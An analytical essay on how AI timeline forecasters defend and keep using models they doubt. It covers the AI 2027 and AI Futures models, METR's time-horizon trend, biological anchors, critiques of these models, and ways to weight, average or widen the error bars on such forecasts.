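The 2022 tournament offers a little evidence on whether accuracy on near-term questions carries over to distant ones. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' scores on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100. It found correlations close to zero, meaning that more accurate forecasters were about as worried as less accurate ones. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence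 exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

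## What do forecasters say for models they doubt?

Nobody can score a forecast for 2040 yet, so people who publish such dates have to defend them by argument. They often begin by conceding a lot. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) introduced the successor to the timeline model published with *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo wrote in the same post that he didn't trust it very much, but "there isn't any single other method I trust more".

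### What exactly do they doubt?

The mildest doubts are about individual numbers. Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that she didn't take Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon literally. Kwa argued in a January note for METR that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% above the previous best.

Forecasters also have more fundamental doubts. The AI Futures Project says that only some of its model's parameters come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Kokotajlo was nervous about relying so heavily on METR's trend because he didn't know whether growth would be exponential or superexponential. He also didn't know how to interpret the horizons, and asked whether an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of one month or of 100 years. Kwa had a similar worry, that doubling an AI's horizon doesn't double the amount of work it can take over, because an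 AI that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways.

Some of these doubts can change a forecast much more than others. The table gives a rough estimate of how much each can change it, using doubling times of 3.6 and 7 months.

| What the forecaster doubts | Example | Change in the date |
|---|---|---|
| A single measurement | The latest horizon is off by a factor of two | 4 to 7 months |
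| A parameter | Horizons double every 7 months instead of every 3.6, between a working week and a working year | 19 months |
| The shape of the curve | Growth is exponential instead of superexponential, in Kokotajlo's version of the model | 5 years |
| The meaning of the measure | An automated coder needs a horizon of 100 years instead of one month | 3 to 6 years |

Many people who doubt a model's numbers, parameters and exact shape still trust its slope, or at least its order of magnitude. Kwa stood by METR's long-run slope in the same note that listed its weaknesses. The AI Futures Project thought it reasonable to extend METR's straight line for at least a few years, though it "wouldn't dream" of doing so confidently for thirty. In February, Kwa tried several variations on the project's model and concluded that any reasonable one would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless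 progress stalled or people deliberately slowed it.

Even if the slope is trustworthy, the doubt about what horizons mean remains. Forecasters can use the slope to predict when horizons will reach a month, but not to determine whether a month is enough.

### Bounds instead of a date

Karnofsky defends biological anchors without claiming that the method can give an exact date. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard. The method assumes that somebody will train a model on the hardest human tasks by brute trial and error, and he doubted that anyone would build transformative AI that way. He expected narrow systems to spread through the economy, attract money and data, and gradually become broader. The method also treats compute as the only major obstacle, when it may be just as hard to give an AI enough practice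 at a task such as running a research project. Unlike climate models, which are meant to include every major influence on temperature, biological anchors leave out factors that are almost certain to matter.

Karnofsky thought the method could still show which dates would be surprising. On Cotra's estimates, by 2060 somebody could afford training runs about as large as anyone could imagine needing, and researchers would have had 40 years to overcome the other obstacles. By 2100, somebody could afford to repeat all the computation of animal evolution. Karnofsky would be mildly surprised if transformative AI hadn't arrived by 2060. For him that usually means a 60 to 65% probability that it will have arrived, but he lowered this to 50% because he thought the claim carried a burden of proof.

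The table compares his probabilities with the range that *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reports between Cotra's most conservative and most aggressive inputs.

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he found defensible | Range from Cotra's inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% | 2% to 45% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% | n/a |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% | 60% to 90% |

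Bounds this wide were enough for Karnofsky, who wanted to decide how seriously to take the idea that this could be the most important century in history. Whether someone puts the chance of transformative AI by 2060 at 25% or 75%, they can conclude that the subject deserves much more attention. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky argued that most of Yudkowsky's critique didn't apply to this reading of the report.

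The best objection is that the bounds depend on the same inputs as the median date. Cotra's conservative inputs give a median of 2090, and her aggressive ones give 2040. The probability of AI by 2100 is high with both sets of inputs, but the conservative probability for 2036 is only 2%, well below Karnofsky's minimum. Biological anchors are therefore much better evidence that AI will probably arrive by 2100 than of how early it might arrive.

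Karnofsky's bounds on the probability of transformative AI by 2036 have had mixed success. His minimum of 10% looks sensible now. But he also had trouble seeing how anyone could justify more than 50%, and forecasters such as Kwa and Kokotajlo now expect AI to take over AI research well before 2036, which would probably lead to transformative AI quickly. A funder deciding whether to work on AI at all could have relied on the bounds, but they would have been much less useful to someone choosing between a three-year project and a fifteen-year one.

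### Showing the reasoning

The AI Futures Project argues that publishing a model lets other people see the forecaster's reasoning. People who forecast by intuition also weigh trends and arguments against each other, but nobody else can see the weights. Building a model requires writing them down, and readers can use the project's website to change the numbers they disagree with.

*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* describes a case in which Kokotajlo strongly disagreed with a forecast by Ted Sanders, a forecaster at OpenAI. When Kokotajlo looked into the details, he found that Sanders expected running transformative AI to take 8 to 10 orders of magnitude more compute than running GPT-4. Kokotajlo thought this was far too high, and the two had a productive exchange about it. If each had offered only a date, they might never have found where they disagreed.

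Criticism improved the *AI 2027* model too. The project paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, for finding errors. In Lifland's version, the corrections that followed lowered the estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. Mowshowitz wrote in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that the way to get such thoughtful critiques is "to post the wrong answer (at length) on the internet" and then listen.

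However, a long technical document can also make guesses look like findings. titotal worried that casual readers would see the graphs and assume that the forecast was a rigorous extrapolation from data. For one of the two methods, the write-up showed a curve fitted to benchmark scores, but the simulation used the authors' own estimates instead. Most readers would not have noticed the mismatch, but titotal could find it, only because the authors had published their code.

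Publishing a model therefore makes its mistakes easier to correct, but the first version may look more reliable than it is until somebody checks it. The December 2025 model predicted full coding automation three to five years later than the *AI 2027* version. The project said that improvements to the model had changed its views more than new evidence about AI had. Revisions like this are a reason to be cautious about the date from a new model.

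### Was the model only a check?

Another defence is that the authors had already decided 2027 was plausible, and used the model only to check that the scenario didn't conflict with known trends.

Lifland's history of *AI 2027* in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, largely supports this. The team began writing in early 2024, when 2027 was Kokotajlo's median. METR didn't publish its time horizon trend until March 2025, a month before the scenario came out, so the trend can't have been the original reason for the date. According to Lifland, Kokotajlo felt that AI was already very good at most things except long tasks, and that companies mainly needed to train it to do those. The timeline forecast served mainly to explain the team's reasoning. They made it late in the project, when moving the story by a year would have taken a lot of rewriting.

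Other forecasts had more influence on the scenario. The team made its compute projections early and put them straight into it, and its forecast of how fast AI would improve after automating coding helped determine the time between milestones.

Checking a belief against a trend is useful when the belief could fail the check. A simple model would expose a scenario that needed compute to grow a hundred times as fast as it ever has, for example. But METR's data rule out very little. titotal drew six curves that arguably fitted the data, each with a plausible story, and compared them with two thresholds for a superhuman coder. The fastest curve reached both in mid-2026. METR's own exponential reached them in 2031 and 2035, and a curve that levelled off at ten hours never reached either. Almost any date would have passed this test, so passing it was weak evidence for 2027. The forecasters replied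 that they agreed, and that this part of the critique would have suited their own blog.

A forecaster may also use a model to check their intuition and end up changing their mind because of it. By December 2025, Kokotajlo had noticed that the new model gave later dates than his intuition. He decided that his intuition was probably wrong and mostly followed the model.

### Fewer parts to tune

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Kwa built a version with eight in about 15 hours and described it in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). He accepted that complex models can be more accurate, but argued that they can be more sensitive to their assumptions, more prone to overfitting and harder to understand. He particularly disliked how strongly the larger model depended on whether time horizons grow superexponentially, so he left time horizons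 out.

Kwa's model assumes that the share of AI research tasks that AI can automate, *f*, follows an S-curve as effective compute grows:

**log(*f* / (1 − *f*)) = *v* × log(*E* / *E*ₕ)**

Here *E* is effective compute, *E*ₕ is the level at which AI can automate half the tasks, and *v* measures how easily gains in capability turn into automation. People still do the remaining tasks, which limits the speed-up to 1 / (1 − *f*). Automating half the work makes research twice as fast, and automating 99% makes it 100 times as fast.

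A hand calculation gives a date close to the model's median of 2032. Kwa thought that AI could automate between 25% and 50% of the tasks in January 2026, and that 1/*v* was between 1.5 and 4.2. With the midpoint of each range and natural logarithms, going from 37.5% to 99% takes about a two-millionfold increase in effective compute. Kwa had compute growing 2.6-fold a year and algorithms improving fivefold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year and the increase takes 5.7 years, ending in autumn 2031. The full model lets the growth rates change, but most of its answer comes from the same formula as any simple extrapolation.

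Even titotal agrees with the general principle that a more complicated model is often worse when the data are sparse and noisy. Studies of forecasting methods in other fields give this some support.

Leaving something out is also an assumption, which weakens this defence. Kwa's model has no superexponential growth in capability, never automates 100% of the work, and doesn't treat the judgement needed to choose good experiments as a separate skill. He made these choices to keep the forecast conservative, but another modeller could just as easily omit factors that slow AI down.

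Even with fewer parameters, a forecaster may not know their values. Kwa took his partly from other timeline models and partly from "asking around", so his agreement with those models is not independent confirmation. He wanted to test the model on pre-2026 data, but thought this probably wasn't feasible because AI had automated so little research before 2025. He put little weight on the exact date.

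### Should anyone act on a toy model?

titotal had no objection to "shoddy toy models" as an intellectual exercise. The objection was to presenting them as rigorous research and, above all, to "basing life decisions on them". titotal, a physicist, expects a model to have strong conceptual support or a good fit to existing data before anyone makes decisions with it, and thought the *AI 2027* model had neither.

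titotal also declined to offer an alternative. Any other model would probably be shaky too, and precise yearly forecasts would make people overconfident. People should instead look for plans that work under extreme uncertainty, and avoid actions that could "blow up in your face" if they turned out to be badly wrong.

The authors replied that nobody can avoid the question. Lifland's example was a person deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot at first and pays off over a career. If they ignore advanced AI because it is speculative, they are implicitly assuming that it is far away, and if they avoid expensive commitments because the future is uncertain, they are assuming that it could be close. Lifland thought it better to make an explicit guess, such as a 10% chance that advanced AI arrives during the degree, and then ask whether the degree is still worthwhile.

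Lifland agreed with the advice to make robust plans but thought it was hard to follow without probabilities. If "extreme uncertainty" means that AI is equally likely to arrive in each of the next thousand years, the chance of it arriving during a three-year degree is 0.3%. If it means giving some weight to what AI companies expect, the chance could easily be 10% or more. The same advice could therefore lead to very different plans.

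Others pointed out that doing nothing is also a bet, and that most people were underreacting to AI. A robust government policy might not even exist, because the best preparation for AI in three years may be quite different from the best preparation for AI in thirty. One reply on titotal's side was that people who want to use models should use many, including some in which progress stalls, and give *AI 2027* very little weight.

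Whether a flawed model matters depends on the decision. Suppose a law degree gains a student 2 units if AI arrives late and loses them 1 unit if it arrives during the degree. The degree is a good bet up to a limit of a 67% chance of early arrival, so a model that raises the chance from 10% to 30% doesn't change the decision. If the student would instead gain 1 unit or lose 4, the limit is 20%, and the same model should change their mind. The corrections to the *AI 2027* model mattered only for decisions whose limit lay between 30% and 55%.

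The AI Futures Project also argues that its model was one of the best available. Karnofsky had similarly called biological anchors the best method at the time for producing a best guess. The obvious alternative, asking experts, looks unreliable. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of every occupation.

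The best available model can still be worse than none. For years, the economist Paul Samuelson's textbook projected that Soviet output might overtake America's, and readers would have done better to ignore the projection. The lack of a better model shows only that the existing one is the best available, not how much weight it deserves. The real disagreement between titotal and the authors is about that weight.

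### How much should a distrusted model count?

One standard way to combine two uncertain estimates is to weight each by the inverse of its squared error. Suppose a forecaster's prior, meaning the forecast before seeing a model, has a mean of 2050 and a standard deviation of 15 years. The model then gives 2035. If its error has a standard deviation of *s* years, and the two errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, the weight on the model is

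***w* = 15² / (15² + *s*²)**

The new estimate moves from 2050 towards 2035 by that fraction of the distance.

| Standard deviation of the model's error | Weight on the model | New estimate | New standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 90% | 2036 | 5 years |
| 15 years | 50% | 2042 | 11 years |
| 30 years | 20% | 2047 | 13 years |
| 60 years | 6% | 2049 | 15 years |

A forecaster who thinks the model is as reliable as the prior should move to about 2042. One who thinks the model's error is twice as large as the prior's should still move to 2047. Distrust reduces the model's weight, but the weight falls to zero only if the model contains no information. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander similarly recommends treating such forecasts as "small updates". He also warns that an unreliable forecast of danger doesn't mean everything will be fine, since the true date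 could be earlier than the forecast as well as later.

The model's error has to include mistakes in its structure, which its published range usually leaves out. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's model gave a median of late 2030 with Lifland's parameters, but Lifland forecast mid-2032, mainly to allow for possible unknown mistakes and shortages of training data. The same adjustment moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Lifland had similarly moved the *AI 2027* model's date from December 2028 to 2030, and was later glad of it. Kokotajlo kept the model's median and widened the range in both directions. By the formula, doubt about a model should move the estimate towards whatever the forecaster would believe without the model, which isn't always a later date. Kokotajlo's intuition pointed to an earlier one.

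The calculation fails if the prior already includes the trend in the model. Suppose a forecaster originally expected 2065, then gave equal weight to the 2035 date implied by METR's graph and arrived at 2050. A model based on the same graph also gives 2035. The forecaster should stay at 2050, but someone who treats the model as new evidence will move to 2045, and another model based on the graph will move the estimate to 2042. Even when the overlap is partial, the best weight on a model can be zero, as it is when the errors of the prior and of the model with a 30-year error have a correlation of 0.5.

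It is hard for forecasters to avoid basing their intuitions on the same evidence as their models. Kokotajlo supported his intuition about an early date by saying, "think about how much progress has happened over the last 5 years". That is also an extrapolation, and it draws on much of the same progress as METR's trend. Agreement between his intuition and the model is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between two independent methods would be.

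The calculation also fails if someone chose the model for its answer. If five unbiased models have independent errors with a standard deviation of 30 years, the earliest date will be about 35 years too early on average. Readers who see only the model with that date can't correct for the bias unless they know about the other four. A forecaster can introduce the same bias with a single model by adjusting its parameters until the date looks right.

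A commenter raised this possibility about biological anchors in *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project*, a discussion of Alexander's retrospective. Cotra made about five changes to the model when she shortened her timelines in 2022, and none of them was simply faster algorithmic progress. The commenter couldn't show that social pressure had influenced these changes, but a model with that many adjustable parts could have produced a wide range of acceptable-looking dates, whatever its author's motives.

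When a model gives a date that is awkward for the forecasters who use it, that suggests they didn't choose it for its answer. The AI Futures Project was famous for a scenario with 2027 in its title, and eight months after publishing it, the group released a model that predicted a superhuman coder in about 2032.

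## What besides accuracy keeps these models in use?

Forecasters' defences of their models may leave out some of their reasons for using them, since people don't always know why they prefer one method to another. A model could stay in use even if it forecast badly because its data is free, readers want a date, or colleagues already use the same chart. There seems to be no systematic study of AI forecasters' motives. The evidence consists of what they have written about themselves, one small survey, and the record of which models they dropped.

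It is much easier to show that such pressures exist than that they affect anyone's choice of model, so the table rates the two claims separately.

| Explanation | Does the pressure exist? | Does it keep the models in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Some data are free and others expensive | Documented | Plausible |
| Readers want a date or a chart | Documented | Plausible |
| Caveats disappear as results spread | Documented | Plausible for the public, unlikely for forecasters |
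| Everyone refers to the same chart | Documented | Plausible |
| Forecasters anchor on published numbers | Documented in other fields, with some self-reports in AI | Speculative |
| Forecasters follow one another | Partly documented | Speculative |

### Free data and expensive data

Simple extrapolations can use public data, such as model release dates, benchmark scores and Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. Fitting a line to those numbers takes an afternoon. Timing people on long tasks is far more expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. METR typically collects about four attempts per task, according to Nguyen and Fithian. At that rate, thirty such tasks would cost nearly $1 million and take about ten years of one person's working time.

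Structural models, which represent the causes of progress, need data that are even harder to get. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that the best evidence of how much AI contributes to AI research is in companies' private records, such as productivity figures and logs of code changes.

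Forecasters rely on a measure that takes a lot of work to produce. Steinhardt (2026) says in *Building technology to drive AI governance* that METR often spends person-months on a single set of evaluations. Everyone else can use the results for free, which is a plausible reason why so many people extrapolate METR's trend, but it doesn't explain why METR put in the work to measure it.

### Readers who want a date or a chart

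*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* suggests that a policymaker with time to track only one indicator should arguably choose METR's. Wall Street also studies METR's chart for signs that the AI boom is fading or speeding up, according to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. The article suggests that people who say the chart is holding up the global stock market may be exaggerating only slightly.

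People who pay for forecasts often show little interest in their accuracy. Gardner and Tetlock (2011) observe in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* that companies and governments spend enormous sums on forecasts and almost nothing on checking them.

This kind of demand better explains why forecasters publish a year or a graph than why they use a trend line to produce it. A funder who wants a date could just as easily get one from a survey of experts. METR's money comes mainly from philanthropies, but there is no public evidence that any of them asked for a chart. Sarma and colleagues also say that decision-makers have historically underused forecasts, partly because they can't see from a probability alone what difference their own choices would make.

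### Lost caveats

METR's 2025 paper was about software tasks. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, complained that people on social media applied its trend to AI in general, and that nobody in the posts he saw considered whether it might fail outside software. *How to game the METR plot* objected to people drawing conclusions about timelines, research priorities, and US-China competition from just 14 samples. Kwa, who wrote much of METR's own account of the chart's limitations, told MIT Technology Review that he expected the caveats to get lost in the hype whatever METR did.

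Sceptics drop caveats as well. In a METR trial published in 2025, software developers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. According to The Star, sceptics treated this as proof that the AI coding revolution was mostly hype. In an early 2026 follow-up, METR estimated that the tools were now probably making developers about 20% faster.

Forecasters sometimes make the problem worse themselves. *AI 2027* has a single year in its title, but in the model that replaced the scenario's forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland each put more than a century between their 10th and 90th percentile dates for superintelligence.

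A model could stay popular with the public if its caveats get lost, because people who never hear about its faults have no reason to want a better one. This can't explain why Kwa and Kokotajlo use such models, since both have written many of the caveats.

### One chart for everyone

METR's chart has become a common reference for people with different views of AI. Optimists cite it to argue that human-level AI is close, and people worried about safety cite it as a warning. Nguyen and Fithian note that the New York Times has called METR "the world's informal A.I. umpire". They also say the chart helped prompt calls for a slowdown in AI development, including from Turing Award-winning computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders.

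Steinhardt thinks AI policy needs public measurements like the Keeling Curve, the record of rising carbon dioxide that became a foundation of climate policy, and finds METR's work a compelling example. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the comparison has limits, because instruments can measure carbon dioxide directly, while a time horizon is a statistical estimate.

A plausible and fairly sensible reason for keeping METR's chart is that a common reference is useful even when it is flawed. People who disagree about the future can argue about the same trend line, and anyone who switches to a better measure can no longer compare their forecast directly with everyone else's.

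A trend's popularity might even make it more reliable. Sarma and colleagues quote Gordon Moore's remark that his law had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because chipmakers knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep to the curve. The semiconductor industry also used the law as a baseline for its technology roadmaps. The Star describes OpenAI and Anthropic competing for longer time horizons, with hundreds of billions of dollars going into data centres and chips in the hope of continuing that trend. They would probably spend most of that money without the time-horizon chart, so its effect on AI progress is speculative.

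### Anchoring and herding

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people watch a rigged wheel of fortune before guessing what share of United Nations members were African countries. The median guess was 25% among those who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65.

Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment on AI forecasters, but Sarma and colleagues report that changing how a survey frames the same milestone can shift estimates of AI timelines by 10 to 15 years.

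The closest thing to direct evidence is a survey from October 2022. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, the forum post that advertised it, suggested that people were treating one another's dates as independent when all of them might come from the same ten or so people. In the survey, 91 forum users said whose views on timelines they deferred to. They named themselves and Cotra most often, each at least twice as often as anyone else. One respondent, who thought they had probably named themselves, later admitted that dates from Cotra and Kokotajlo had heavily influenced views that felt like their own.

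The respondents were volunteers, so the survey can't show how common this is among forecasters. It also had no question about why anyone used a particular model.

Since then, Cotra has written that she defers heavily on timelines to engineers at METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The AI Futures Project's office is one floor above METR's in Berkeley. Even the RAND report thanks both Cotra and Kokotajlo for their feedback.

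How much herding weakens agreement between forecasters depends on how closely their errors are related. Suppose *n* forecasters are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of *ρ*. Their average forecast is then only as accurate as the average from this many independent forecasters:

**effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)**

Sarma and colleagues argue that the case for earlier dates is stronger because several independent methods have moved toward them, but they also warn that shared networks and incentives can lead to correlated errors. Even a moderate correlation would remove most of the extra evidence. With a correlation of 0.1, fifty forecasters provide as much evidence as between eight and nine independent ones, and with a correlation of 0.5, they provide as much as about two.

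Some forecasters try to limit how much they rely on other people's opinions. In *Broad timelines*, one says they usually give probabilities closer to their own view than to the one they hold after considering what others think. They add that the two are hard to separate, because their own view comes from talking to many people.

Herding explains why forecasters give similar dates better than it explains why they use trend lines, since a group could just as easily converge on a survey or an intuition. It also doesn't necessarily make forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo once argued that people copying one another was a main reason their timelines were too long.

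### Weather, climate and banking

Kenneth Arrow, who later won a Nobel Prize in economics, was a US Army weather officer in the Second World War. Marginal Revolution's *Kenneth Arrow, weather officer* (2018) quotes a history that has him joining a weather research unit in North Carolina in September 1943. Some of his colleagues had to forecast the weather a month ahead. In Arrow's own account, quoted by Syll (2014), in *Why economic forecasting is such a worthless waste of time*, statisticians found these forecasts no better than chance. The forecasters accepted this and asked to stop making them. The reply, as Arrow remembered it, was that the commanding general knew the forecasts were no good but needed them "for planning purposes". (In Gardner and Tetlock's version, Arrow himself discovers the problem and warns his superiors, so the story has changed as it spread.)

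The general could have planned around the usual weather for the month, which would have been just as accurate and less misleading. If Arrow remembered correctly, the army kept a worthless forecast only because its planning process required one. Short-range forecasts were much more useful. According to Time's *Science*, Eisenhower followed his meteorologists' advice when he chose 6 June for the Normandy landings.

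The law created a similar need in climate economics. US agencies use cost-benefit analysis to assess regulations, so they needed to estimate the harm done by each extra tonne of carbon dioxide. In 2010 they combined results from three models of the climate and the economy into a central estimate of $21 a tonne. Three years later, the MIT economist Robert Pindyck called such models "close to useless" for policy. He argued that their equations for economic damage had no real basis, and that their results depended heavily on an arbitrary choice of how much to discount future harm.

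The agencies kept using the models. A federal court had already rejected a fuel-economy rule that gave carbon reductions no value, because the value, though uncertain, was "certainly not zero". In 2023, partly in response to criticism, the Environmental Protection Agency adopted newer models, with a central estimate of $190. The whole approach came into doubt only after the change of government in January 2025, when the Trump administration withdrew the earlier estimates and told the agency to consider abandoning the calculation altogether.

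Banks measure risk with value-at-risk, the loss they expect to exceed on only a small share of days, such as 1%. Since the 1990s, international rules have let banks use it to calculate how much capital they need. It doesn't show how large the losses will be on the worst days. At the 1% level, a bank's losses should exceed the figure on two or three of the 250 trading days in a year, but during the financial crisis some large banks exceeded it well over ten times a year.

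In 2016 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, decided to base capital requirements on expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days, instead of value-at-risk. If losses follow a bell curve, the two measures are almost the same, at 2.34 and 2.33 standard deviations. The gap widens when extreme losses are worse than a bell curve implies. The committee kept value-at-risk for testing banks' models because it is easy to count how often losses exceed a fixed figure.

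Regulators dropped value-at-risk for one purpose because it had visibly failed and a better measure could be calculated from much the same data, but it stayed in use for another because it was convenient. The general and the US agencies also needed a number for an official procedure. AI timelines are rarely needed for such procedures, although Anthropic's safety policy does use a growth rate. Official demand is therefore probably a weaker reason for keeping AI forecasts than it was in these three cases.

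### Do forecasters keep the models because nothing beats them?

Forecasters may instead use simple models because they have found nothing better. If so, we would expect them to drop a model when a better one appears. If habit and audience demand matter more, we would expect them to keep using the most famous model even after its faults become clear.

Forecasters have given up famous models fairly quickly. In 2022 anchoring and herding protected the biological anchors model about as much as they could protect any AI forecast, since Cotra was the outside forecaster people followed most. Within four years, benchmark trends had largely replaced that model. Cotra now works at METR, and wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that METR's time horizon was the most useful framework for making benchmark results intuitive. Sourbut (2026) suggests in *A (Slightly) Mechanistic Theory for Exponentially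 Increasing AI Time Horizons?* that the time horizon was so attractive because it is one of very few measures of AI progress with both a somewhat meaningful scale and a somewhat predictable trend.

The switch doesn't rule out herding, because forecasters who follow the leading members of their group could also adopt a new model together. METR's decision to replace its task suite is harder to explain as herding. METR had an eager audience for more striking numbers, but it warned readers that the highest ones were unreliable and built longer, expensive tasks. The AI Futures Project also changed its preferred method from METR's trend to coding uplift in August, when METR's chart was already famous.

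These replacements were all extrapolations too, which fits the view that forecasters haven't found a better kind of method. In Tetlock's study of about 280 experts and 28,000 predictions, mostly about politics and economics, the average expert was slightly less accurate than simple rules that predicted more of the same. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual forecasters in its 2022 tournament were no more accurate than a trend rule. In Tetlock's study, though, formal statistical models were more accurate than both the experts and the simple rules, so better methods can exist where there are enough data.

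AI forecasters may lack a better method partly because few people have tried to build one. Sarma and colleagues find that single teams or individuals produce most of the influential models, that independent researchers haven't systematically tried to reproduce the results, and that alternatives have received little investment. Forecasters can therefore sincerely say that nothing beats their model, even though hardly anyone has tested a serious competitor. The best test would be for several outside teams to build models without seeing the published dates, then compare their forecasts with the trend line's on new data.

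## Which alternatives are more robust?

### Wider error bars

A forecaster who distrusts a trend line can keep it and state how wrong it is likely to be. Farmer and Lafond's random-walk formula gives the typical error based on the length of the record, how far ahead the forecast extends, and the size of a typical yearly shock. They tested it on the costs of other technologies, so applying it to time horizons means assuming that a typical shock is about three-quarters the size of a year's progress, as they found for those technologies.

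GPT-2 had a time horizon of about two seconds in February 2019, and by November 2026 the best models had reached about 40 hours. That is 16 doublings in nearly eight years, or 2.1 a year, so a typical shock would be about 1.6 doublings. The typical error *τ* years ahead is then

**1.6 × √(*τ* + *τ*²/8) doublings**

The table extends the trend from 40 hours, counting 167 hours to a working month and 2,000 to a working year.

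| Years ahead | Typical error | Central forecast | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 doublings | 1 working month | 25 hours to 7 working months |
| 3 | 3.3 doublings | 1.6 working years | 2 working weeks to 64 working years |
| 10 | 7.6 doublings | 42,000 working years | 7 working years to 240 million |

(The range for next year starts below 40 hours because a random walk can go backwards. The best model's horizon can't, unless METR revises its measurements.)

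These error bars would have worked well in 2026. The long-run trend predicted 16 hours for 20 November, and the result was 1.3 doublings higher. The formula gives a typical error of 1.4 doublings for a forecast made in January, so a miss of this size was ordinary, though it surprised many forecasters.

The error that makes the ten-year range look useless matters less when forecasting dates. At 2.1 doublings a year, an error of 7.6 doublings moves a date by 3.6 years. The same trend reaches year-long tasks in mid-2029, with a typical error of about plus or minus a year and a half. That is precise enough for some decisions, but it doesn't show whether year-long tasks are the right threshold.

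The range is probably still too narrow. Good and bad years came in runs in Farmer and Lafond's data, which made typical errors about 40% larger than the basic formula predicts. The formula assumes a constant underlying growth rate, so it can't represent AI speeding up its own development. It also needs a long record. The full version, which also estimates the size of the shocks from the data, divides by zero when there are only three yearly changes, so it can't give a finite error bar for an extrapolation based only on yearly progress since 2024.

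### Averaging models and judges

Combining forecasts is another easy improvement. METR's three fits from January predicted 16, 28 and 62 hours for 20 November. Their geometric mean is 30 hours, closer to the actual 40 than any of the three. This worked because the fit to data since 2024 was too high and the other two were too low. If all three had been too low, the average would have been worse than the best of them.

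Averaging several methods helps less when their errors are correlated, just as agreement between forecasters is weaker evidence when they copy one another. If three methods are each typically off by four years and their errors are independent, their average is typically off by 2.3 years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average is typically off by 3.7 years, which is too small an improvement to justify much extra work.

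In August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated the arrival of an automated coder in three ways, from time horizons, from coding uplift and from AI companies' revenue. Lifland and colleagues took the surprisingly similar dates as a somewhat encouraging sign of robustness. But all three methods estimated the same input to the same model, the effective compute that an automated coder needs. Less than three months later, METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing was unexpected under the model, whichever method was used. Agreement on the compute needed could not rule out an error in the modeled speed of progress.

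Each forecaster chose their own weights for the three methods and then adjusted the result. Their August dates for an automated coder assume that companies go as fast as they technically can.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

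Averaging the three medians gives about January 2029 but hides the most important disagreement, which is how likely a long delay is. Averaging the probabilities for each year preserves that disagreement. In an earlier explanation, the AI Futures Project guessed that, apart from the parameters, the biggest difference between Kokotajlo and Lifland was "vibes-level": Kokotajlo felt that progress in coding agents was leading to an automated coder in 2027 or 2028, while Lifland felt it would take longer. Both intuitions are worth including in an average, but they are weak evidence for a forty-year difference in the tail.

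### Models that represent the causes

The model behind those forecasts describes a loop. Human programmers and AI write the code for experiments. That code, the computing power available for experiments, and "research taste" (skill at choosing which experiments to run) determine how quickly a company finds better algorithms. Better algorithms and more training compute raise effective compute, which makes the next AI better at coding and at choosing experiments. Once AI has automated coding, most of the acceleration comes from its research taste, and the loop continues until AI reaches superintelligence. In August, Lifland and colleagues updated the model to include the time needed to train a new AI before anyone can benefit from a better algorithm, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model.

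Kwa's simpler model for METR keeps the loop but leaves out research taste. Its main equation is

**growth of *S* per year = (*L* / (1 − *f*))^*α* × *C*^*ζ* × *S*^(1 − *β*)**

*S* is software efficiency, *L* the number of human researchers, *C* compute, and *f* the share of research tasks AI can do. Dividing by 1 − *f* reflects people moving to the tasks AI can't do. The exponents *α* and *ζ* set how much labour and compute matter, and *β* sets how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

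The model's date of 2032 depended mostly on two parameters, *β* and the speed at which capability gains turn into automation. Kwa found that both would have to be unfavourable to push the median past 2036. The balance between labour and compute hardly affected the date, because both were growing quickly.

Epoch AI's GATE model, published in 2025, includes a larger feedback loop that the other two leave out. Investors spend part of the economy's output on chips and AI research. The resulting effective compute automates a growing share of all work, which raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more compute. GATE's dates depend on the user's inputs, so it has no fixed forecast to compare with the others. One of those inputs is the effective compute needed to automate all work, the same unmeasured quantity that biological anchors tried to estimate. GATE also assumes that investors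 foresee the gains from automation, and with the default settings they invest far more in AI than companies did in 2025.

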